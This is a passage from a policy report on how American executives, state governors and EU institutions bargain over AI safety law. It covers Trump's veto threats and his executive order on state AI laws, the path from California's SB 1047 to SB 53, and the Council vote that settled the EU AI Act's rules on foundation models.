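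By September the leaders of several AI companies were asking for more oversight. On September 14 Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and he blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for efforts to limit the technology. He added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things (The Korea Times, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*, 2026). A week later he told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026).

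He also made a broader threat that fall. On October 23 he said gridlock would mean "I veto everything", and just before the election he said he would become "Mr. Veto". He predicted that Democrats would tire of this after "a month or two" and make deals.

Trump softened after the Republican defeat. In a CBS interview broadcast on November 8, he said he did not mind guardrails on AI safety but did not want to put the country "in a deep second position" behind China, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). He said the risk "can be managed" by the Justice Department, which he claimed had threatened the head of a major AI company with jail. When the interviewer asked what he would like to do with a Democratic majority, he named immigration, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026).

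On November 28, the president wrote about AI again, saying that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term "Super Intelligence" mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. His statement concerned only AI's name, so it is not evidence of whether he would sign a safety bill.

### Bargaining with a president who changes his mind

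Senator Bernie Sanders finds some hope in this record. He told NPR that Trump "changes his mind every day" and may still be open to persuasion on AI safety (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*). The same habit makes any concession unreliable. CNN's *Trump’s regrets on immigration enforcement, and other takeaways* observes that Trump's conciliatory moments usually give way to old grievances. In the CBS interview he called his deportation policy too tough, but he had just chosen its architect, Stephen Miller, as his chief of staff.

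The president's veto threats reveal less about his position on AI bills than they appear to, because he aimed them at whatever a Democratic Congress might send, and several AI bills have Republican sponsors. Besides the AI Kill Switch Act, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes a bill by Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer on standards for identifying and monitoring AI agents. Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed requiring developers to build in a way for people to shut down their systems, but the Senate blocked his bill in September.

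Two of Trump's preferences have changed less than his tone. He objected to falling behind China in November 2025 and again in September and November 2026, and he prefers controls that his own administration runs. A bill that let the Commerce Secretary decide whether to suspend a model might therefore appeal to him more than one that relied on independent auditors or state regulators. Democrats would have to decide how much discretion to give an administration they distrust.

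Uncertainty about Trump's position can also favor asking for more at first. In a hypothetical case, sponsors value a law by its strictness and see a 30 percent chance that he would accept rules at 4 on the strictness scale, a 40 percent chance that he would accept 2 but nothing stricter, and a 30 percent chance that he would accept nothing. If they have only one attempt, a bill at 2 is worth 1.4 on average (70 percent of 2), and a bill at 4 is worth 1.2 (30 percent of 4). If they can send 4 first and fall back on 2 after a veto, the average rises to 2.

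That advantage shrinks if Trump expects the milder bill to follow, because he may then veto a bill he would otherwise accept. Each attempt also takes weeks of Senate time. Sponsors would do best to start early in the two-year Congress and have a milder text ready, since a favorable mood may pass before they can write one.

Democrats disagree about whether to send Trump bills they expect him to veto. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who is likely to become the Senate majority whip, does not want to spend energy on "aspirational" bills that are sure to fail. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants to send Trump a bold bill every week. The vetoed bills would form a platform for the 2028 election and could become law in 2029. A Data for Progress poll found that about three in four Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents want Congress to pass priority bills even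 if Trump is likely to veto them, according to Truthdig's *Veto This*.

Casar's plan is hard to apply to AI legislation because a safety bill without the support of four Republican senators would be filibustered and never reach Trump. Brendan Boyle, who is in line to chair the House Budget Committee, has suggested using one large reconciliation bill to force Trump to act, but most duties on AI developers would fail the Byrd rule. Casar's plan would work for a bill with a few Republican supporters, and a veto would then put Trump at odds with members of his own party. Sanders's proposed ban on developing superintelligent AI is unlikely to reach the president.

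### Acting by executive order

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Congress can reverse one by passing a law, but the president can veto that law, so the president usually needs the support of only a third of one chamber to protect the order.

The earlier example of the gridlock interval shows how far the president can move policy on his own. The president is at 1, the senator who decides an override is at 2, and the middle of the Senate is at 5. Suppose federal rules stand at 4 and the president has legal authority to loosen them. If he moves them to 2, the senator at 2 will not help to restore them. If he moves them all the way to 1, that senator would accept anything below 3, and Congress could pass a bill just below 3 and override his veto, so he does better to stop at 2.

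State laws are harder for a president to change because he has no direct authority over them. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, Trump instead told federal agencies to pressure the states. Lau and colleagues describe the order's instructions, and Broadband Breakfast covers their results up to late November 2026.

| Part of the order | What agencies must do | What followed |
|---|---|---|
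| Litigation task force | The attorney general must form a group whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws | The Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced the act before any court ruled |
| Broadband condition | The Commerce Department must deny states with "onerous" AI laws the part of their broadband money that is not for building networks | Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and the program's rules became uncertain |
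| Agency reviews | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission must look for ways to challenge state laws, and other agencies must review their grants | The FTC proposed a policy statement in July and asked for comments; attorneys general from 22 states and Washington, D.C., opposed the communications agency's efforts |

Colorado is the clearest sign that the order had an effect. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based mainly on notices to the public. EPIC, a privacy group, said the new law had removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The federal lawsuit may have encouraged the change, but Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had also sued, so the order was not the only pressure on the state. The law concerned how organizations use AI in decisions about people, so it falls outside this report's definition of a frontier-AI measure.

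The broadband condition was a smaller threat than the one the Senate rejected in July 2025 because it covered only money left over from building networks. Broadband Breakfast's November account of the year's attempts at preemption mentions no money that the government withheld. Even an empty threat can influence a legislature that is still writing its budget, but this one has not generally stopped states from regulating AI. Six months after the order, they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law that year even though a technology trade group asked him to veto it.

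The FTC's proposal made the largest legal claim, that a law like Colorado's is preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC rejects that claim, and Republican Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida had similarly objected to the original order, saying "an executive order can't block states". He is right about the order itself, because an order can only tell officials to use powers they already have. A rule that displaces state law has to come from the Constitution, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress authorized.

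### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). At the event, Trump stressed self-regulation over government rules, as AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) reports.

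Like the FRONTIER Act, the accord asks for outside audits, but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The December order, by contrast, binds federal agencies. The accord needed no vote in Congress because it changes no law, and any company can abandon it without asking the others.

The accord could still affect legislation. Companies that already pay for outside audits have less reason to oppose a law that requires them, and may want one that makes their competitors pay too. But Trump can cite the accord as a reason not to sign such a bill. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether the companies keep their promises.

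### How long an order lasts

A president can revoke a predecessor's order as easily as issue a new one. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025 and did not issue a fuller order on AI oversight until June 2026. That order dealt with cybersecurity and retreated from stricter oversight of the industry.

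Trump's December order is just as easy to reverse. A president who takes office in January 2029 could disband the task force and drop the broadband condition on the first day. Congress might act sooner by denying the task force money in a spending bill, which Trump would have to sign or veto as a whole. Neither step would restore Colorado's old AI law, because the state legislature would have to pass it again and the governor would have to sign it.

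## State legislatures and governors

States have passed far more AI laws than Congress has. In most states, one party holds the governorship and both chambers, and with no equivalent of the U.S. Senate's sixty-vote rule, that party can usually pass a bill without votes from the other party.

### One party and simple majorities

In California, an ordinary bill passes with 41 of the 80 votes in the Assembly and 21 of the 40 in the Senate. Democrats have held about three quarters of the seats in each chamber in recent years. A sponsor could therefore lose nearly twenty Democrats in the Assembly and still pass a bill there without Republican votes.

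Lau and colleagues report that the November 2026 elections gave Democrats full control of six more states from 2027 and brought their total number of governors to 30, their first majority since 2011. They suggest that states may move faster than Congress on technology policy.

One-party control makes a law possible but does not guarantee one. According to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, attempts at comprehensive state AI laws have struggled against resistance from technology companies and other businesses and discouragement from the federal government. Where the minority party cannot block a bill, opponents need allies in the majority. In California, they are most likely to find them in the committees that control spending and in the governor's office.

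### California's suspense file

California bills that would cost the state money usually have to get through the suspense file, a list of bills that each chamber's appropriations committee sets aside and decides on all at once. The Senate committee uses it for bills that would cost the state's general fund more than $50,000, and the Assembly committee for bills that would cost more than $150,000, according to the California School Boards Association's *Legislature’s Appropriations Committees hold critical suspense hearings*. Twice a year, the committees announce which bills may proceed. CapRadio's *California’s suspense file shapes legislative agenda for final weeks of session* (2024) describes the process as "somewhat opaque", since a committee can hold a bill without much public debate.

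These thresholds are low enough to catch almost any frontier-AI measure. SB 53 mainly makes companies publish documents, but state officials still have to receive incident reports and enforce the law. The California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), estimated that the Office of Emergency Services might spend a few million dollars a year on this work. The bill could also cost the Department of Technology hundreds of thousands. SB 53 and SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, each had to clear the suspense file in both chambers.

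On August 13, 2026, the two committees decided on more than 850 bills. They held about a quarter of them, according to the *Legislative Update* from CSAC, which represents California's counties. One of the held bills was AB 412, on copyrighted material in AI training data. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) gives vote counts for bills that passed, such as 7 to 0, but none for AB 412, so voters cannot tell from it which senators opposed the bill or why.

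The committees consider more than cost. In August 2024 Anna Caballero, who chaired the Senate committee, said the state's budget deficit had made members look for cheaper bills. But Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly committee, said it had made several reparations bills a priority even though some were expensive. The same day, the committees advanced SB 1047 but blocked a bill to stop police from using facial recognition as the basis for an arrest. In another round, they blocked plans to curb AI-manipulated prices but approved a bill that would make developers of advanced models assess catastrophic risks, as LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI manipulated prices* reports.

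The committees can also require changes before letting a bill through. In August 2026 the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved a bill on employment training records only with an amendment that narrowed its scope, according to its *Suspense File Hearing* (2026). SB 1047 went through the same committee process two years earlier and lost both its proposed regulator (the Frontier Model Division) and its criminal penalties for lying to the authorities, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

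As in Congress, the full chamber could in principle overrule the committee, but in practice an appropriations committee in California has more power than most committees in Congress. It reviews nearly every significant bill, whatever the subject, and decides hundreds of them in a day, when few members can risk a fight over any one bill.

### The end of the session

California's legislature works in two-year sessions, and unfinished bills lapse at the end of each session, as they do in Congress. A bill held in the first year therefore has better prospects than one held in the second. The August 2026 hearings came near the end of a session, so CSAC described the bills that failed to advance as effectively dead.

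A deadline can also help a sponsor who has a deal ready. Legislators rewrote SB 53 on September 5, 2025, and sent it back to a policy committee, which approved it on September 11. The Assembly passed it on September 12 and the Senate on September 13. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records that legislators suspended several procedural rules. The speed left some groups little time to study the final text and object.

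Many bills reach the governor after the legislature has finished work for the year, which gives the governor more power. SB 1047 passed on August 29, 2024, two days before the session's deadline for passing bills. When Newsom vetoed it a month later, Wiener had to wait for the new legislature before he could try to pass a milder version.

### Changing a bill without vetoing it

*Veto Bargaining* (2000), by the political scientist Charles Cameron, examines how American presidents use the threat of a veto to win concessions. The reasoning applies equally to governors. Legislators who know what a governor will refuse can change the bill before they send it. The governor then signs it, so a count of vetoes misses the threat's effect on the law and understates the governor's power.

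Suppose that, on the earlier strictness scale, the status quo is at 0, the legislature's median member is at 6, and the governor is at 1.5. The governor then accepts anything below 3. Legislators who know this pass a bill just below 3, and the governor signs it. The governor has kept the law about three points below what the legislature wanted without vetoing anything.

Suppose the legislators wrongly believe that the governor is at 3 and would accept anything below 6. They send a bill at 5.5, and the governor vetoes it. The legislators' mistake causes this veto, since the governor's position and formal powers have not changed. Legislators may also provoke a veto on purpose because they prefer a public dispute to a weak law.

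A veto threat works only if legislators believe it. A governor at 4 prefers a bill at 6 to no law, so a threat to veto it looks like a bluff. But a governor who expects the legislature to try again may veto a bill despite preferring it to no law. Suppose the governor is at 2 and the legislature sends a bill at 3.5. Signing it would leave the law 1.5 points from the governor's ideal in each of the next two years, for a total of 3. A veto would leave the law 2 points away in the first year, but if the sponsors then returned with a bill at 2, the distance in the second year would be zero. The total would be 2, so the governor would do better by vetoing the first bill.

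Sponsors cannot tell from a veto alone how much they need to give up, so they may come back with a weaker bill than the governor would have accepted.

### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer would also have had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed.

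The bill would also have barred developers from making a model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

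The most demanding part of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was a developer's duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Judges would have had to consider how good the developer's safety protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it and how it compared with those of similar developers, but none of these factors would have been conclusive. A developer could therefore have followed its own protocol fully and still lost in court because the protocol was too weak.

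The attorney general could have sued for damages and asked a court to order changes. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. A developer that had spent $500 million on computing power would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one.

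The Senate first passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. Legislators amended it ten times in all, according to FastDemocracy's bill history, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Bustamante's summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory attributes the largest changes, made in mid-August, to advice from industry. Wiener said the amendments addressed industry leaders' main concerns, though not every request.

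Opposition grew even as amendments weakened the bill. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 on August 28. The next day, nine senators voted against the amended version, compared with one in May. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that the bill had worried prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi. More than 125 entertainers signed a letter supporting it. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that Newsom told a technology conference the bill had "created its own weather system".

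Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He made three main objections in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). The bill selected models by size and training cost, although smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. It did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, so it would apply strict standards even to basic functions. It also was not based on enough evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

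Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before regulating, and he wrote that a state law "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He also promised to work with the legislature. Wiener therefore had a reason to try again, but little guidance on how strict the next bill could be.

### What changed in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group of experts on frontier models. Its leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Newsom asked the group to help develop "workable guardrails" based on evidence. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency requirements and protection for employees who report problems. Wiener carried out its advice through SB 53, a bill he had introduced that January.

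*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final version, describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". The bill covers models above the same computing threshold, but it mainly requires developers to publish and follow a plan they write themselves.

| | SB 1047, vetoed September 29, 2024 | SB 53, signed September 29, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
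| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers with the fullest duties | All developers of covered models | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it; publish a report on each new model |
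| Complete shutdown | Developers must be able to carry one out | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the computing cost of training, or 30 percent for later violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| Updating the threshold | A state agency, by regulation | The legislature, by passing another law |
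| Final Assembly vote | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Final Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |

A developer breaks SB 53 mainly by failing to publish its plan, departing from it or misleading the public about its risks. The law does not set a level of safety that a model must meet. A developer that follows a weak plan may comply, though a court could have found the same plan inadequate under SB 1047.

Newsom's stated objections do not explain the difference between his two decisions very well. He had criticized SB 1047 for selecting models by size and cost, yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and applies its most extensive duties only to the largest companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups pointed this out in a letter on SB 53. They argued that small developers can also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, and noted that Newsom's own working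 group had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. SB 53's main duties also do not depend on whether people use a model in a high-risk setting.

SB 53 met Newsom's demand for evidence, since it followed an expert report he had requested. But most of the provisions it dropped were those that would have burdened developers most, including the duty of reasonable care, the limits on release and the larger penalties. One plausible reading is that Newsom objected mainly to how much the law demanded of companies, and that his message stressed design problems because those objections were easier to defend.

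*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) emphasizes the state's ability to monitor and respond to serious incidents. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) includes a statement that the law fills a gap left by the federal government. Congress had also failed to act in 2024, so that argument alone cannot explain Newsom's change of decision.

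### Who won the concessions

Much of the narrowing took place late. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give auditing companies time to develop. The September 5 amendments removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.

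Another amendment affects who can change which developers the law covers. Earlier versions let the attorney general do this by regulation, while the final version requires the Department of Technology to advise the legislature on changes. If AI companies find ways to build dangerous models below the threshold, both chambers will have to pass a new bill to extend the duties to them, and a future governor can veto it.

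According to the committee's analysis, the changes answered opponents' concerns. But the Chamber of Commerce and its allies still opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and they wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They also objected to sending the state quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments. Two other industry groups opposed the bill outright, although some groups may not have had time to revise their positions after the last amendments.

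Newsom signed the bill without those further changes, so he was willing to accept more than the trade groups were. Wiener publicly thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation". According to The Hill, Newsom had hinted at his support the week before he signed. These accounts suggest that the governor's office helped write the final text, but they do not identify which cuts it asked for.

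An endorsement from Anthropic, a major developer, may also have made SB 53 easier to sign. The company contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. It said the rules would formalize practices that it and several competitors already followed, and would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by abandoning them. A law that makes companies continue their existing practices burdens them less than one that lets a court judge whether those practices are good enough.

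In the terms of veto bargaining, Wiener sent Newsom a bill in 2024 that was beyond the governor's limit, learned that he would refuse it, and returned with one inside the limit. The case does not show where the limit was. Newsom may have been willing to accept audits in 2030 or a $10 million penalty, so the sponsors may have given these up unnecessarily. The concessions may also not have been the only thing that persuaded Newsom, because by the second decision he had an expert report and the support of a leading AI company.

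### Why the legislature did not override the veto

California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote of each chamber (54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate). SB 1047 had passed the Senate with 30 votes, three more than an override requires, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six too few. Fifteen Assembly members had not voted, and because the threshold is based on all seats, abstaining on an override would have had the same effect as voting against it.

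Democrats alone had enough Assembly seats to override a veto, which takes 54 votes. But two of the bill's 48 votes came from Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, so more than a dozen Democrats had withheld their support even before the governor took a position. An override would have needed at least six more members, many of them from the governor's own party, to vote publicly against him.

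The legislature never held an override vote. California's legislators last overrode a governor during Jerry Brown's first period in office, more than forty years ago. Overrides are rare partly because vetoes often arrive after members have gone home, and partly because every member needs the governor to sign other bills. Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen measures on specific AI risks in the preceding month. He could also reduce individual items in the state budget, a power that most governors have and the president lacks. A legislator who helps override the governor on one bill may lose the governor's support on several others.

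SB 53 passed with 59 votes in the Assembly and 29 in the Senate, more than enough in each chamber to override a veto. The bill was probably less safe than those votes suggest, because members had good reason to expect Newsom to sign it and could vote yes without defying him. Congress, for example, passed the Colorado water pipeline bill unanimously but did not override its veto.

The veto of SB 1047 also shows that a governor from the majority party can still be a veto player. If Newsom's preferences had fallen among those of the legislators whose consent the bill needed, his veto would have been absorbed, meaning that he would have signed anything they passed. Instead, he refused a bill that a majority in each chamber supported. A governor answers to the whole state rather than a single district, and Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50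 leading AI companies. When a bill divides the majority party, analysts cannot infer the governor's position from party affiliation.

### Threats, rewrites and vetoes in other states

Connecticut shows how a governor can stop a bill without vetoing it. In 2024 and again in 2025, the state Senate passed a broad bill on the use of AI in important decisions. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, opposed the bill and threatened to veto it in 2024. The Democratic-controlled House let it die without a vote in both years. According to Broadband Breakfast, legislators of both parties passed a different bill on May 1, 2026, with safeguards for AI in employment, consumer services and platforms for young people. Lamont signed it.

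In New York, the governor won changes to a frontier-AI bill after the legislature had passed it. The RAISE Act cleared both chambers in June 2025 and was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in October, according to MultiState (2025). Hochul signed it in December under an established New York procedure called chapter amendments, in which the governor signs a bill as it stands and legislative leaders promise to pass agreed changes soon afterward. The agreed version moved the act closer to SB 53 and lowered the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

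Hochul had more time to negotiate than Newsom had with SB 1047. A New York bill can wait for months before it formally reaches the governor, so she and the sponsors could bargain over the text while she could still veto it. The California legislature had already finished when Newsom received SB 1047 on September 9, and he had to accept or reject it within weeks. If California had a procedure like New York's, he might have signed a reduced SB 1047 in 2024 instead of waiting a year for SB 53.

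By 2026, other states could model their laws on the bargains that the Democratic governors of California and New York had accepted. Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, that year. Sponsors elsewhere can copy such a law with less risk of a veto, and companies that already comply with one have less reason to fight another. MultiState suggested in 2025 that similar laws in California and New York could also be harder for the federal government to preempt.

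Virginia's HB 2094 would have placed duties on companies that develop or use AI for high-risk decisions, such as hiring or lending. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March 2025. Democrats held only 21 of 40 seats in the state Senate and 51 of 100 in the House of Delegates, so they had no realistic chance of an override, and the bill's sponsors had to write something Youngkin would sign. Because he belonged to the other party, they had more reason to expect a veto than Wiener did.

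Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed a similar bill, SB 205, in May 2024 despite reservations, and attached a letter urging legislators to improve the law before it took effect in February 2026. By signing first, he gave up his strongest means of getting those changes. The new duties would begin on schedule unless both chambers agreed to revise them, so supporters of the law could keep them in place by refusing.

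Legislators failed to agree on a revision in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that August they agreed only to postpone the law until June 30, 2026. They passed the replacement in May 2026, weeks before that date. Polis got a milder law two years after he asked for one, whereas Hochul had a commitment to specific changes before she signed.

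## Bargaining over AI law in the European Union

The Commission, the European Union's executive, decides whether Parliament and the Council receive a proposal, but it cannot veto the law they adopt. An American governor, by contrast, can veto a bill after the legislature passes it.

### From proposal to law

AI laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure, which usually has four steps:

1. The Commission publishes a proposal.
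2. Parliament and the Council each settle a negotiating position. A member called the rapporteur leads the work in Parliament. In the Council, the country that holds the presidency, which rotates every six months, looks for a text that enough governments support.
3. Negotiators for both institutions agree on one text in trilogues.
4. Parliament and the Council each vote on that text.

By the fourth step the text is close to a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because any amendment would reopen the deal.

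The Commission can withdraw a proposal until the Council acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this power in 2015, but required the Commission to give reasons. The Council can adopt an amendment by qualified majority if the Commission supports it, but normally needs unanimity among the 27 governments if the Commission opposes it. Parliament and the governments can only ask the Commission for a proposal, so even a large majority that wants to loosen an AI law has to persuade the Commission first.

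### Why three large countries cannot block a law

Thirteen governments can block a proposal in the Council, because that leaves fewer than the 15 needed to pass it. A smaller group can also block it if it includes at least four governments that together represent more than 35 percent of the EU's population. If fewer than four vote against, their share of the population doesn't matter, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*.

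The table applies these rules to the 2026 population shares in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025), which come from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

| Governments opposed | Number | Share of EU population | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 3 | 46.84% | No: they need a fourth |
| France, Germany, Italy, Malta | 4 | 46.97% | Yes |
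| France, Germany, Austria, Hungary | 4 | 37.79% | Yes |
| Spain, Poland, Romania, Netherlands | 4 | 27.38% | No: their population is too small |
| The 13 smallest countries | 13 | 9.57% | Yes: only 14 governments remain |

France, Germany and Italy together have far more than the 35 percent of the EU's population that a blocking minority must exceed, but they still need a fourth government. Malta, with 0.13 percent of the population, would serve as well as Poland. Opponents who can't win over any of the three need at least eight governments to pass 35 percent.

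A blocking minority must include at least four states so that a very small number of the most populous countries cannot prevent a decision, as the Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers* explains. People often overlook this requirement. During the AI Act negotiations, for example, an analyst said in GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* (2023) that France, Germany and Italy could form a blocking minority on their own.

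The three could still have had the vote postponed while the Council looked for a compromise, but the Council could have outvoted them afterwards. According to CVCE, a research center on European integration, opponents can have a vote postponed if they represent at least 55 percent of the population share required to block, or about 19 percent of the EU's population.

### The paper of November 2023

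Foundation models are large models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that can do many tasks and that other companies build into their products. The AI Act calls them general-purpose AI models. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and included no specific duties for developers of these models. Parliament added such duties to its position in 2023, and the Spanish presidency of the Council then worked on a version with stricter rules for the most powerful models.

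France and Germany objected that the rules would hurt homegrown companies such as the French startup Mistral. Parliament's representatives ended a meeting early after an attempt to remove the model rules. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, later said he would have put the Act's chances that day at "maybe 0% or 10%", according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

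On November 18, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. They argued that the risks come from how people apply AI and not from the technology itself, so the Act should regulate systems and their uses. Under their proposal, developers of foundation models would follow a code of conduct and publish a technical sheet for each model, with its intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would write guidelines. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that companies would face penalties only after repeated breaches of the code.

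Parliament would not accept a law without binding rules for these models. Brando Benifei, one of its two rapporteurs, had already considered leaving the rules out of the Act and letting a future AI body and later implementing measures supply them, but he did not want to delegate the question. After the paper appeared, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) predicted that binding rules would not get a qualified majority in the Council. That forecast assumed that at least one more government would side with the three. Talks on November 27 ended without progress on the models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

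### The December trilogue

The decisive trilogue began on the afternoon of Wednesday, December 6. Negotiators talked for 22 hours, settled the rules on AI models, and stopped on Thursday. They returned on Friday morning to discuss surveillance and national security, and reached a deal shortly before midnight after more than 37 hours of talks, according to Agence Europe, a news service that covers the EU institutions.

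| Question | What each side wanted | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for model developers | Parliament: binding rules. The three governments: a code of conduct | Binding rules in two tiers |
| Role of the codes | The three governments: codes instead of rules | Codes help developers comply with the rules |
| Penalties | The three governments: none at first | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaching duties |
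| Energy use | Parliament: a public report | A reporting duty for the most powerful models |
| Live biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places | Parliament: a ban. The Council: more freedom for police | A ban with exceptions, such as preventing terrorist attacks |
| Military uses | The Council: an exemption | Exempt, even when an outside contractor runs the system |

In the lower tier, developers must keep technical documentation up to date, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The upper tier is for models that pose "systemic risk". Their developers must also evaluate them, run adversarial tests, assess and reduce risks, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents.

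A model falls into the upper tier automatically if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The AI Office, a new body within the Commission, can add other models based on criteria such as the number of parameters and business users, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which relays a Euractiv report. Open-source models are largely exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

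Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed on models and that the Council had the upper hand on security. Its report from the last day of talks, *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out*, described the rules on models as close to a compromise the Commission had drafted. The two accounts are consistent, because the Commission's compromise kept binding duties and used codes only as a supplement, which put it much nearer to Parliament's position than to that of the three governments.

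The blocking rule may explain why. Suppose the status quo is at 0 on the strictness scale, France, Germany and Italy are at 1.5, the next most reluctant government is at 3, and Parliament is at 6. The three states would reject any law above 3, so if they could block alone, that would be the limit. But they need a fourth government to block, and the next most reluctant one would accept any law below 6. In this invented example, the four-state requirement raises the limit from 3 to 6.

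The example leaves out the rest of the Act. Governments voted on the whole text, including rules they liked, so a government could object to the duties on models and still prefer the Act to no law. Parliament, too, may have accepted the police exceptions in exchange for the rules on models. The order of the talks fits such a trade but is weak evidence of one, because the negotiators could have reached the same results by bargaining over each subject separately.

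### The search for a fourth government

France, Germany and Italy declined to endorse the AI Act deal before the winter break, according to Bird & Bird's *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*. President Emmanuel Macron said it was "not a good idea" to regulate AI more than countries such as the United States did. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, complained that the hurdles for large models would put newcomers at a disadvantage. Akin's *Germany, France, and Italy to Agree on Common Position* (2024) reported both criticisms and pointed out that the three governments would need one more to block the Act.

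Poland was one possible partner. It joined them in pressing governments' concerns at a debriefing on December 15, according to Axios' *EU isn't done with its AI Act yet* (2023). The four countries had over 55 percent of the EU's population, by the figures that took effect in January 2024 (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827*, 2023). If all four had voted no or abstained, the Act would have failed.

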